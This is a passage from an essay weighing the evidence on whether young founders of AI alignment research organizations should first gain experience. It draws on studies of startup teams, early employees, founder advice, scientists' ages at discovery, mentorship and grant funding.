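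A reasonable guess is that several years of relevant work raise a founder's chance of a good result by 10 to 20 percent. A founder with a 10 percent chance at 26 would then have an 11 or 12 percent chance after those years. The true gain could be zero, or it could be larger for someone who gets an unusually good job or for very rare successes. In the census data, founders with three years in the same narrow industry were about 2.4 times as likely to reach the top 0.1 percent. If a third of that advantage was selection, as in Portugal, the ratio would fall to about 1.9, but nobody has checked whether the same share applies.

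A lottery could provide much better evidence. Researchers have run randomized tests of advice to founders, but not of several years of work experience. A funder with more good applicants than grants could randomly give half of them money to start immediately and the other half a three-year job in an established organization, followed by the same grant. The two groups would have similar ability on average, and equal grants would reduce the effect of differences in savings. The funder would have to follow everyone, including those who liked the job and never left, because one drawback of waiting is that some people never start anything.

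The study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent. Together, the two groups would be about seven times the size of the AI safety field in 2025. A smaller study could ask experts to score each person's plan for an organization after three years, without telling the experts who had spent those years in a job. About 175 people in each group would be enough to detect a moderate improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. This smaller study would show whether the job had improved people's plans, but the funder would still have to wait to learn whether better plans led to better organizations.

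## What cofounders, early staff and advisers can supply

A founder of 26 may not need to have all the experience her company will use. She can take on an older cofounder, hire people who have done similar work, or ask for advice. A cofounder usually expects a large share of the company and an experienced employee expects a salary, while an adviser may ask for nothing. When she is wrong, a cofounder can refuse to go along with her, but an adviser can only keep advising against the decision.

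### Teams with different backgrounds

D'Acunto, Tate and Yang (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Teams*, studied about 118,000 American firms that started in 2010 with two to ten employees. They counted everyone on the first payroll as part of the founding team, so their results cover cofounders and early staff together. They listed the industries in which each person had worked for at least a year since 2002 and treated each industry as a set of skills.

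A team's diversity score was 1 − Σp², where p is the share of the team's past working time spent in one industry, and the sum covers all its industries. Two people who had worked only in software score 0. If one had worked only in software and the other only in hospitals, for equally long, they score 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.5. The version that best predicted growth used only the last industry each person had worked in. On that version, the average team scored 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

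Among firms that survived five years, a team diversity score one standard deviation higher went with 3.8 percentage points more growth in staff. The average firm grew by 23.4 percent, so this is a relative increase of 16 percent, or about 0.15 of a job for a firm that starts with four people. The relative increase in sales growth was 10 percent. The difference in staff growth was larger in industries that employ many scientists and engineers, at 7.4 points over three years, compared with 2.1 points elsewhere. A score one standard deviation higher also went with a 2.2-point higher chance of reaching the top tenth of the industry for growth, from a base of about 10 percent.

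Most of this advantage came from differences between team members. Teams of people who had each worked in several industries grew only slightly faster and closed somewhat more often. This is encouraging for a young founder who has had time to learn only one field well, because she can look for people who know others. The published version of *Entrepreneurial Teams* adds that the gains came mainly from startups in innovative industries and from those whose members could coordinate easily.

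Founders with good ideas may attract a wider range of people. To test this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at firms that lost an original employee who then took no other job during the period covered by the data, usually because of retirement, family duties, death or a similar reason. These firms were 4.2 percentage points less likely to survive to the end of their second year if no remaining team member shared the lost employee's industry background. This is better evidence than the raw correlation, but an employee with a unique background may also have been harder to replace in other ways.

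Diverse teams did better on some measures, but their firms were more likely to close. An increase of one standard deviation in team diversity was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point higher chance of closing within five years. About 47 percent of all the firms closed in that time. Teams whose members were also generalists accounted for most of the difference.

### Founders of different ages

A young founder looking for an older partner is seeking a mix of ages as well as industries. In the same study, teams with more varied ages took on more staff, but their sales grew no faster and they were no more likely to survive. They may have needed more people to do the same amount of business.

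Younger teams grew faster on average. By the study's estimates, a team with an average age of 30 would increase its staff over five years by about 15 percentage points more than a team averaging 45, if both survived. The older team would be about 1.6 points more likely to survive. This seems to conflict with the census study of founders because the two measure different things. D'Acunto and colleagues compared only firms that began at the same small size. They also included every early employee in the average age, and used it to predict ordinary growth rather than one-in-a-thousand growth.

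Azoulay and colleagues found that the founders of the fastest-growing firms had an average age of 45.0. A young founder can't tell from that average whether to look for an older partner, because a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old have the same average age as two 45-year-olds.

Mixed-age teams could do as well as others even if nearly all of the most successful teams were middle-aged throughout, because mixed-age teams may be rare at every level of success. People tend to start companies with friends and colleagues, who are often about their own age. If 3 percent of all founding teams combined someone under 30 with someone over 45, and 3 percent of the top teams did too, these teams would be as likely as others to reach the top. A funder would need to know the success rate of mixed-age teams to advise a 26-year-old on whether to look for an older cofounder.

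### What companies lose when an early employee dies

Companies often do badly after an early employee leaves, but people also tend to leave companies that are already in trouble, so it is hard to tell whether the departure caused the decline. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this problem by studying deaths at or before the age of 60. Such deaths rarely have anything to do with the company's prospects, so they remove people from companies almost at random.

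The researchers found roughly 25,000 American startups in which one member of the first-year team had died. They matched each with a firm that had not had such a death. The paired firms had the same age, industry, state and legal form, and their remaining original teams were similar in size and average age. The two groups had been growing at the same pace before the deaths, which suggests that the matching worked.

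In corporations, the study counted the three best-paid people as founders if they were there from the beginning. In businesses with a single legal owner, it counted the owner and the two best-paid employees. Everyone else who worked there in the first year was an early joiner. Over the next five years, losing an early joiner reduced both staff and revenue by about 6 percent compared with the matched firms. Losing a founder reduced staff by about 25 percent and revenue by 29 percent. The damage was still visible ten years later. Companies recovered within about five years from losing someone they had hired in their second year.

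Much of the difference between losing a founder and losing an early joiner comes from closures. Firms that lost a founder were 26 percent more likely to close within a year, while those that lost an early joiner were 2 percent more likely to. Among firms that stayed open, losing an early joiner reduced staff by 3.5 percent, about half the 6.9 percent reduction from losing a founder.

The study only partly supports the idea that a young founder should hire experienced people at the start. If early employees were valuable because they knew the industry, losing someone who had worked in it or a closely related one should hurt a company more than losing someone who hadn't. Choi and colleagues found no significant difference. Companies did suffer more when they lost someone who had earned a high salary in an earlier job, but that salary could reflect ability, training or both.

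Choi and colleagues think early employees matter because they carry the company's routines, relationships and unwritten knowledge. People build up much of this after they join, which fits the finding that an early joiner's sudden death reduced staff by 6 percent in a company's first six years but by 10 percent in the next six. A 24-year-old who joins in the first month might become as hard to replace as a 50-year-old. A sudden death also disrupts a company in ways that never hiring the person would not, so these figures don't measure what a company gains by hiring someone experienced.

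Young founders, who could gain the most from experienced staff, may also have the most trouble hiring them. Founders who had earned high salaries tended to hire early employees who had also earned high salaries. Part of the reason must be that some industries pay everyone more. But a well-paid manager of 45 probably also has more former colleagues to call, and more savings to pay them with, than a researcher two years out of a doctorate.

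### Senior staff in AI startups

AI tools could reduce the number of experienced people a company needs, or make those it hires more important. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with others of the same age in the same industry. Stan (2026), in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*, explains that the first group meant companies that use AI in their own work and also build it into what they sell. The sample included companies that went through Y Combinator from 2020 to 2024 and American startups that first raised venture capital in those years.

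The AI-native companies were 25 percent smaller but had similar valuations. Their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower. Burleigh (2026) reports in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men* that the share of senior employees was about 20 percent higher. The difference in size was smaller outside Y Combinator, at 12 percent among the wider group of venture-backed companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

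These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of a smaller workforce. A conventional startup of 20 people might have five senior employees and five juniors. A comparable AI-native startup would have 15 people, including four or five senior employees and about three juniors. Its young founder would therefore need to recruit about as many experienced people as the founder of a conventional startup, with fewer juniors to support them.

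These findings describe a company's employees, not its founders. They can't show whether young founders of AI companies succeed more often, or whether those who hire senior staff do better than those who don't. The similar valuations don't show this either, because companies with strong technology may attract both investors and senior engineers.

Bena and colleagues have some evidence that AI can replace specialists. The extra startups they found in industries exposed to generative AI also appeared in regions with few specialized workers and little venture capital, where founders may be using AI for work they would otherwise have hired someone to do. If AI replaces employees, graduates could find it harder to gain experience in a job before founding a company. Burleigh reports that the share of staff aged 21 to 25 at large public technology companies fell from 15 percent in January 2023 to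 6.8 percent in August 2025.

### Advice from other founders

Advice is an inexpensive way for founders to draw on other people's experience. *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized experiment at a three-day retreat for technology founders in Mysore, India, in January 2016. The researchers randomly paired 100 founders, and each pair spent two days exchanging advice on managing people and growing their companies. The companies had about 13 employees on average and the founders' median age was 37, so most of the founders were not beginners.

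Before the retreat, the founders answered questions about how often they set goals with their teams, measured performance, gave feedback and made expectations clear. The researchers combined the answers into a score for how actively each founder managed. One standard deviation on this score was roughly the difference between doing these things monthly and weekly. Because the pairing was random, founders with good prospects were no more likely than others to get an active manager as a partner.

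Two years later, founders whose partners scored one standard deviation higher had companies that were 28 percent larger and 10 percentage points more likely to have survived. For a typical company, that meant two or three more employees and an 85 percent chance of survival instead of 75 percent. The two results overlap because the researchers counted closed companies as having no employees.

These effects are large for two days of conversation, and the sample is small. With 100 companies, of which 74 survived, chance would typically move the survival estimate by four or five percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 19 points. Companies that had been through an incubator or accelerator (programmes that train and support startups) happened to get active partners more often, but adjusting for this did not change the result.

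The experiment shows that who gives the advice matters, but not whether advice is better than none, because every founder received some. Founders with passive partners did worse than those with active ones, and some may have done worse than if they had stayed at home. The difference between the two groups held when Chatterji and colleagues adjusted for the partner's age, experience, training and contacts, and for the size of the partner's company. A young founder choosing an adviser might therefore learn more by asking how candidates run their own teams each week than by counting their years in business.

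The advice made little difference to founders who had a business degree or had been through an incubator or accelerator, whether it came from a good partner or a bad one. They may already have known what an active manager would tell them, or they may have trusted their training over a stranger's opinion.

Accelerators may have a larger effect than a few days of advice. Chatterji and colleagues say a more active partner's effect on survival is a third to a half the size of the accelerator effect that Hallen, Bingham and Cohen estimated in 2014, which implies an accelerator effect of 20 to 30 points. But accelerators select the companies they admit and provide contacts and often money, so their results don't measure the value of the teaching alone.

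### Choosing advisers and deciding when to stop

Founders at the retreat got their advisers by random draw. Elsewhere, founders have to choose their own, and those with the least experience are probably the worst at it. Chatterji and colleagues expected founders without management training to want more guidance but be worse at recognizing bad advice. An adviser's confidence isn't much help in judging the advice either, because earlier work the researchers cite found that managers can describe their own practices in detail but can't tell whether those practices are good.

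Asking more people helps a founder less than it seems to. Suppose two advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, independently of each other, about whether to launch a product now or wait. They agree 58 percent of the time, and when they do, they are right about 84 percent of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a founder with no judgement of her own has to guess. Overall she makes the right choice 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had asked only one of them. Adding a third such adviser and following the majority would raise this to 78 percent, or less if all three learned their trade at the same company and make the same mistakes. A founder with some experience gains more from the second adviser, because she can sometimes tell which of the two is wrong.

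According to D'Acunto and colleagues, research by Lerner and Malmendier (2013) suggests that people make better decisions about whether and when to start a company if their peers have founded one. It is harder for a founder to rely on others when deciding when to stop. Employees lose their jobs if the company closes, and an investor with fifty companies may prefer that each take risks that no single founder would choose. An outside adviser has less at stake but usually sees only what the founder chooses to show. An experienced cofounder knows the company and shares the loss, so she is probably the best person to ask, but she may be just as attached to the company as the founder is.

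The decision to give up on a company seems to rest mainly with its founders. Choi and colleagues studied deaths among founders and early joiners, and found that companies were much more likely to close in the year after losing a founder than after losing an early joiner. However, a founder's death can also remove the owner or the person who did most of the work, so not all of those closures were decisions to give up.

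## Age, apprenticeship and independence in scientific research

The founder of a research organization usually does research and also directs other people's, and the best age for each may differ. A 27-year-old can have the most original idea in her field without knowing how to choose projects for eight people, and a 50-year-old may run a group well while most of its new ideas come from younger members. Researchers know much more about age and discovery than about age and leadership, because papers, patents and prizes have dates, but nobody records when a scientist became good at running a group.

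### How old people are when they make great discoveries

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) uses data on 547 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. The ages are those at which people did the work that made them famous, not when they received a prize. About 42 percent of the achievements came in people's thirties, 30 percent in their forties and 14 percent after 50. Only 7 percent came at 26 or younger, the age at which Einstein and the quantum physicist Paul Dirac made major contributions.

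The average age of discoverers rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight when Jones adjusted for field and country of birth. Part of the rise reflects an older population, because this average, like the average age of successful founders, depends on how many people there are of each age.

Jones used American census records to allow for this. He estimated that great innovators began active research at about age 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, and that the age of greatest potential rose from about 30 to nearly 40. Older innovators did not become more productive to make up for the later start. The estimates barely changed when Jones compared innovators with the whole population, with all workers, or only with scientists and engineers. However, like the census figures on founders, the estimates compare different people at each age.

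### More to learn in each generation

Jones's explanation is that knowledge accumulates, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. If people need to understand A, B and C to discover D, their successors must learn all four before they can make the next discovery.

The age at which Nobel laureates finished their doctorates rose by about four years per century. They may have had more to learn, or universities may simply have kept students longer. Jones therefore also considered how broad people's expertise was. If one researcher masters two topics in four years and her successor masters one and a half in six, the time per topic has doubled from two years to four. In earlier work on ordinary American patents from 1975 to 2000, Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent later, at a rate of six years per century, and were less likely to switch fields between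 patents. Teams were also growing. People who train for longer and still end up more specialized probably do have more to learn.

The world wars provide a better test of whether training is necessary, because chance largely decided who was between an undergraduate and a graduate degree when war broke out. People in that position finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, though Jones found little such delay after the First. The delay after the Second World War suggests that maturity alone is not enough, but the war also disrupted much else in scientists' lives, so lost training may not explain all of it.

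In Jones's simple model, a researcher who trains for another year produces nothing that year but does better work in every later year. If her ability doesn't otherwise change with age and she has 35 working years left, the extra year has to raise her yearly output by about 3 percent to make up for the lost work. With ten years left, it has to raise her output by 11 percent. A junior researcher in a good group usually does useful work while learning, so she loses less output during an apprenticeship than the model implies.

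### Why new fields can favour the young

Physics was a temporary exception to the trend. Jones found that physicists' ages at their doctorates and at their great discoveries fell early in the twentieth century, reached a low in the late 1920s as quantum mechanics became established, and then rose again. The other Nobel fields, which had no comparable revolution, did not show a similar dip. When existing theory fails, some of what older scientists know stops being useful, and newcomers can reach the frontier quickly.

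Two other changes may have helped young physicists. Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports that the share of great contributions in physics that were theoretical peaked in 1933. Theorists don't need to raise money for a laboratory or spend years learning to run one. The article also reports that most laureates early in the century had their doctorates by 25. Because quantum mechanics was only one revolution, we can't tell from the physics data how much each of the three changes mattered.

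Einstein and Dirac both had long educations and built directly on existing work, so a new field can still require a lot of older knowledge. Its newness helps young people most when that older knowledge has become irrelevant or when they can learn what they need in a year or two.

### The timing of a scientist's best paper

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) compared each scientist's papers with one another, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. It covered 2,887 physicists, as well as scientists in other fields, and measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. Most scientists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first.

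Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. Most-cited papers still tended to appear when scientists were fairly young, because scientists published more in those years, not because those papers were better. To test this, the researchers kept the dates of each scientist's papers but shuffled the citation counts among them. The most-cited papers came at the same times in the shuffled careers as in the real ones.

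Suppose a scientist writes four papers a year from 30 to 40 and two a year from 40 to 60. By 60 she has written 80 papers, half of them in her thirties. If each is equally likely to be her best, her best paper has a 50 percent chance of coming in her thirties and a 25 percent chance of coming in each of the next two decades. Someone who looked only at the dates of best papers might conclude that she was twice as good in her thirties, although the quality of her work never changed.

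John Fenn did his Nobel Prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Frank Wilczek won the prize for his first published paper, which he wrote with his doctoral adviser, David Gross, who shared the prize. A student's early success often owes something to a supervisor who suggested the question or knew which approach was promising. This is less of a problem for Sinatra and colleagues' result, which held when they excluded papers with more than one author, though a student can also write a paper alone on a question her supervisor chose.

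Sinatra and colleagues' finding covers scientists only from their first paper onward, so it is compatible with Jones's. People may need longer training than they once did before they can contribute at all. But the finding gives little reason to expect that, once they are publishing, any one paper will do better because its author is older.

#### Ability, luck and output

Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's citations as Q × p, where Q is the scientist's ability to make the most of a project and p is the project's potential. They treat p as luck that varies from paper to paper. In their data, Q stayed stable over a career. The variances they report imply that p accounts for about 82 percent of the variation in citations between papers, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of that may not be luck in the ordinary sense, because p includes anything that differs between one scientist's projects.

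Writing more papers gives a scientist more chances of a great one, but the gain is fairly small. On the same estimates, doubling her output from 20 papers to 40 would typically raise the citations of her best paper by about a third, while a Q one standard deviation higher would raise the citations of every paper by nearly 60 percent. A researcher who writes half as many papers because she manages a group might therefore expect her own best paper to get about a quarter fewer citations. Her group's work could easily make up for that if she directs it well.

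If ability is stable, people who do well early should also do well later. In an analysis of 320,564 researchers with at least 25 years of publishing experience, reported by Nature in 2026, early high performance was the best predictor of high performance late in a career. This fits a stable Q, but early success also brings jobs, grants and good students, which could produce the same pattern. The analysis also left out everyone who stopped publishing before reaching 25 years.

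*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that a scientist's top papers tend to come close together, even though each could come at any point in a career. The same was true of artists' most expensive works and directors' highest-rated films. A funder who sees a researcher produce one excellent result may therefore have some reason to expect another soon, whatever the researcher's age. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that the timing of the best paper was not random among tenure-track faculty at American universities, but was random in comparison groups such as scientists at government laboratories. This suggests that incentives can affect when people do their most influential work.

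### Whether younger scientists are more disruptive

Papers by young and old scientists might have equal impact but contribute in different ways. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes a study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, published in *Science* in May 2026. As time passed after their first publication, scientists made more new connections between existing ideas but wrote fewer "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that replace older work.

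The researchers also found that the work scientists cite gets older by about one month for each year of their careers. According to Pittwire (2026), the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their first publication. Senior scientists also lead their collaborators to cite older work. Steimer suggests that leadership and administrative duties leave senior researchers less time to keep up with new research. If so, someone who founds an organization at 27 may lose that time early in their career.

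The claim about disruption depends on an index of how later papers cite a piece of work. The index takes the number of later papers that cite the work but not its references, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides by the number that cite the work, its references, or both. A paper with only three citations can count as disruptive. If two of the citing papers cite none of its references, the third does cite them, and no other later paper cites those references, the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

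*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) used the study's own data to show that the index can give strange results. About 57.5 percent of papers from Iraq and 56 percent from Nigeria had a positive score, compared with 26.9 percent from China, although scientists in all three countries had been publishing for about the same number of years on average. Larrègue and Gingras think the index may partly reflect the circumstances of small or poorly funded research systems, or authors replacing international references with local ones.

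Their criticism is strong enough that a high score can't be treated as proof of a breakthrough. It is less clear that the criticism explains the change within careers, since a scientist usually stays in the same field and often in the same country. But older scientists could score lower simply because they cite more classics. Later authors will probably cite the same classics, which makes the older scientist's paper look less disruptive even if its idea is just as new. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) reports that the timing of a scientist's most disruptive paper is not entirely random, but it uses the same kind of measure, so it has the same weakness.

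### Early work with leading scientists

A young researcher who decides to wait before founding an organization must still choose whom to work for. In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) studied 22,601 scientists in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who had published for at least 20 years. They looked at which of these scientists had, in the first three years of their careers, written a paper with a top scientist, defined as someone among the most-cited 5 percent in the field that year.

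Having an early top coauthor was associated with the largest difference among people whose early records were outside the top tenth for papers, citations and institutional prestige. In this group, 27.2 percent of those with an early top coauthor had become top scientists by the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7 percent of the rest. More than 75 percent of people in the top tenth on all three measures became top scientists, with no significant difference between those with and without an early top coauthor.

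Li and colleagues then matched pairs of researchers with similar early records, only one of whom had a top coauthor. Over the next 17 years, that researcher's papers received 14 to 24 percent more citations each, depending on the field. Li and colleagues also estimated the effect on becoming a top scientist, using a regression that adjusted for early papers, citations and prestige. The odds ratios were only 1.14 to 1.19. Taken at face value, those would raise a 15.7 percent chance to about 18 percent, a much smaller gain than the rise to 27.2 percent.

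Even the smaller gain could come from selection, because top scientists choose whom to work with and may notice talent that a publication record doesn't yet show. Li and colleagues accept that they can't remove this problem, though they think the collaboration itself is the more plausible cause. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers, made the general point to Undark that two scientists who look identical on paper may differ in their letters of recommendation or how well they present their work. The sample also includes only people who stayed in research for 20 years, so it can't show whether an early top coauthor helped anyone to stay.

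If the benefit of having an early top coauthor is real, some of it comes from access rather than skill. Researchers who had one went on to work with more top scientists, including new collaborators. *Birth of prominent scientists* reports that people who entered science with a highly productive researcher were about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves, and that joining a productive group had almost the same effect. Contacts and reputation would also help someone who later founds an organization, but they wouldn't by themselves make her better at choosing what it should work on.

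#### Mentors who later won prizes

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to separate mentors' skill from their reputation, using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors whose careers were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, until one of them won a major prize. Students who joined before the prize could not have chosen that mentor because of it.

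The future prizewinners' students were about five times as likely as the other students to win prizes. After adjusting for other differences, including the students' own citations and number of coauthors, Ma and colleagues estimated that they were about twice as likely. The two groups got their first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the others, 28 a year compared with 37, and then overtook them. This is some evidence that they were not simply better from the start.

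The students may still have differed in ways that nobody measured. Talented students could also have helped their mentors win. If a student does much of the work behind a prizewinning discovery, her later success is as much evidence of her own ability as of her mentor's influence. Ma and colleagues found similar results for students who graduated at least ten years before the prize, but prizes often reward old work, so this doesn't rule out that explanation. Clauset and his colleague Daniel Larremore told Undark that researchers need to learn more about how well-prepared students contribute to their mentors' success.

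Ma and colleagues think the successful mentors passed on knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to select a problem, frame a question and respond to reviewers. Much of this is research judgment, the ability to choose questions and approaches that prove worth the effort. A founder needs this judgment even more than an employee, because she chooses questions for everyone who works for her.

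The most successful students had moved on to topics their mentors didn't study, and had written only a small share of their papers with their mentors. That suggests an apprenticeship should end, but the small share may partly be a result of a long, productive career rather than a cause of it. A student who writes ten papers with her mentor has shared half her work if she writes 20 papers in her career, but only 5 percent if she writes 200.

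A second mentor may help more than extra years with the first. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* describes a 2018 analysis of almost 19,000 researchers in which postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than graduate mentors did. (A postdoc is a temporary research job after a doctorate, usually in someone else's group.) The trainees who did best combined the ideas of two mentors with somewhat different expertise. Better researchers may also get more choice over where to do a postdoc, so selection could partly explain these results too.

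### Starting a research group early

American biomedical scientists usually wait a long time for independence. The R01 is the standard grant for an independent project from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Scientists who won their first R01 or equivalent grant in the 2025 financial year had a median age of 42, and the median has been 42 or 43 since 2021, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026). Those with a PhD and no medical degree had a median age of 41.

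This is the age at which NIH funds people, not the age at which they become capable of running a group. Many will have led a small group for years on money from their university, and it can take several applications to win a grant. The success rate for these grants fell from 21.6 percent in 2023 to 13.0 percent in 2025, according to NIH (2026). A scientist with an average chance each time would need between four and five applications at the 2023 rate and nearly eight at the 2025 rate. The median age has not yet risen in response.

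A small NIH scheme, the Early Independence Award, lets new PhDs and newly trained clinicians skip the postdoctoral stage and start their own research programmes. The median age of recipients for whom it was their first major grant was between 33 and 36 in each year from 2021 to 2025. They are younger than other grant winners mostly because only people who have recently finished their training can apply.

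NIH's call for applications, in NJIT's *NIH Director’s Early Independence Awards (DP5 Clinical Trial Optional)*, states that most new doctoral graduates would benefit from postdoctoral training. The award is for the few who have already shown unusual maturity and produced original research, and whom the usual training would needlessly delay. As with the Thiel Fellowship, the recipients are so highly selected that their success would be weak evidence of how typical researchers would do with early independence.

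NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute's *Final Report of the Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative*, an independent evaluation of how the faster start affected awardees' research and careers. Small samples, as well as selection, limit any such evaluation. At the recent rate of 12 or 13 awards a year, the scheme produces fewer than 40 awardees in three years. If half of a comparison group of the same size reached a goal such as a permanent post, about 80 percent of the awardees would have to reach it for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

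The fairest comparison would be between people who narrowly won the award and people who narrowly missed it, because reviewers judged them about equally good. Pooling applicants from many years could provide enough people to compare. But the scheme has had interruptions. NIH cancelled the 2026 round because of administrative delays and expects to offer awards again in 2027.

New tools may also be changing how soon researchers lead others. According to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, Evans and colleagues analysed more than 40 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who adopted AI became research leaders nearly 1.5 years earlier than those who didn't and published three times as many papers. Ambitious scientists may be quicker both to adopt new tools and to seek promotion, so AI need not have caused the whole difference. The finding also doesn't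 show how well the leaders' groups did.

### Companies built on scientific research

In *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1998) found that the main explanation for when and where American biotechnology firms appeared was the presence of leading scientists who were actively publishing discoveries about genetic sequences. The techniques behind these discoveries were new and hard to learn from papers alone, so firms benefited from being near people who had used them.

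The study compares places and times, not the careers of individual founders, so it doesn't show that a leading scientist makes a better chief executive. A younger founder might get much of the same benefit by working with such a scientist or recruiting one as a cofounder. The places that attracted leading scientists may also have had other advantages for new firms.

Roche, Conti and Rothaermel (2020), in *Different founders, different venture outcomes*, compared biomedical startups by their founders' backgrounds, using data on 2,998 founders and 1,723 companies. Companies started by academics were less likely to be sold or listed on a stock market than those started by non-academics. This fits Chatterji's finding that former employees of medical device companies benefited from knowing about marketing and regulation, which few academics learn in a laboratory.

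The comparison may also reflect what academics choose to commercialize. A professor might start a company around an early discovery that needs ten more years of work, while someone from industry might wait for a product that is nearly ready to test. The professor's company would then be less likely to succeed on these measures even if both founders were equally capable. A professor who keeps a university post may also work at the company only part-time.

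## How far startup evidence applies to alignment research organizations

A professor who starts a biomedical company must eventually sell a product or license an invention, whereas most alignment research organizations give their findings away and rely on grants. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies increasingly do AI safety work themselves, as do nonprofits that are better funded and faster than universities. A young researcher who founds an alignment organization is therefore usually starting a nonprofit or a small company. She has some of the same problems as the founders in the startup studies, but several differences change how much experience she needs.

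### Research findings instead of revenue

A founder of Andon Labs, which builds tests of AI systems, entered Y Combinator straight from college. The founders' first idea didn't work, but three weeks after giving it up they were working on a new one that brought in revenue. Beginners can recover quickly from a bad idea if customers refuse to pay for it.

Research organizations usually wait much longer than startups to find out whether they are on the right track. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish. In Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he estimated that a researcher releases a report every six months to two years. At that rate, a founder would have one to six reports to learn from after three years. Even a well-received report may not have helped with alignment. Habryka thinks higher scores on alignment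 benchmarks are poor evidence of progress, because the benchmarks don't track the problem well enough.

People who know an organization well can disagree about whether it is getting better or worse. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who wrote the post and helps run MATS, said the programme had raised its standards with every round for four years. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and measures of technical ability such as mentors' ratings and a coding test had improved. Habryka thought the typical participant had obviously got worse, and that half of the participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd denied this. Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth programme guessed that quality had fallen slightly, although the fourth also had more very incompetent people.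 Better test scores can't settle the argument because Kidd and Habryka value different skills, whereas the owners of a shop could at least look at their sales.

Experience before founding is more valuable when feedback is slow and ambiguous. Kidd argues that people learn to found organizations best by doing it, but they will learn less if they can't tell which of their decisions were wrong. An alignment founder has to use her own research judgment to work out much of what a company founder would learn from customers. She needs less of the marketing and regulatory knowledge that helped the medical device founders Chatterji studied, though she still has to know what would persuade an AI developer to adopt her methods.

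### Funders and AI companies as judges

An alignment organization has to convince funders long before anyone knows whether its research was useful. One commenter on Kidd's post wrote that nonprofits in the field get most of their feedback from funders, AI companies and the San Francisco Bay Area's view of which work is prestigious, a view the companies largely determine. Anyone who wanted to grow a lot also depended on a single funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), whose outlook the commenter considered close to Anthropic's. A founder who mainly wanted to build a large organization would therefore tend to do work that AI developers or this funder already approved of.

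The same commenter had more confidence in "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they see more work that needs doing than they can do alone. Kidd accepted that the field could concentrate too much on popular research topics. He said MATS tries to prevent this by choosing some mentors for the diversity of their views and by requiring people to declare conflicts of interest.

Funders can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to an organization's work. Habryka told Chen that in a recent round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's main funders, about 25 organizations had expected quick grants, but the fund decided not to make such grants to advocacy groups. Habryka guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The fund also asks each adviser to read every application. There can be hundreds, including many outside the adviser's own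 subject.

Even a careful funder will keep funding many weak organizations. Suppose that 10 of 100 new organizations do useful research, and that a funder judges 80 percent of each group correctly. The funder will renew grants for 8 of the useful organizations and 18 of the others, so fewer than a third of the survivors will be doing useful research. Survival is therefore weaker evidence of success than it is for a company that has to keep its customers.

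Grants remove one advantage of older founders, because a researcher with no savings can pay herself a salary from the first day. Money may also become easier to get. Chen had heard a guess that donations would total about $100 million in 2026 and $10 billion in 2027, and Habryka found the second figure plausible. Chen expects good projects and people to be scarcer than money. When undergraduates propose new funds, he would rather they start projects that others can fund. This is a reason for some people to found an organization sooner, but more money would also help weak organizations continue.

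Chen prefers projects that charge for something, because they get more feedback from reality than a nonprofit that does research or vaguely builds a community. He approved when the Effective Altruism Global conferences began selling tickets, since the sales gave some indication of how much people valued the events. But sales measure a product's value to its buyer, and an alignment company's most likely customers are AI developers. They may pay more for a method that makes their models more useful than for one that shows a model is unsafe to release.

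### Staff numbers as a measure of success

Habryka says Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, has historically been the slowest-growing organization in the field. In 2026 he thought it might hire three people. The census study would have ranked Lightcone low for growth, even though many alignment researchers rely on LessWrong to publish and discuss their work.

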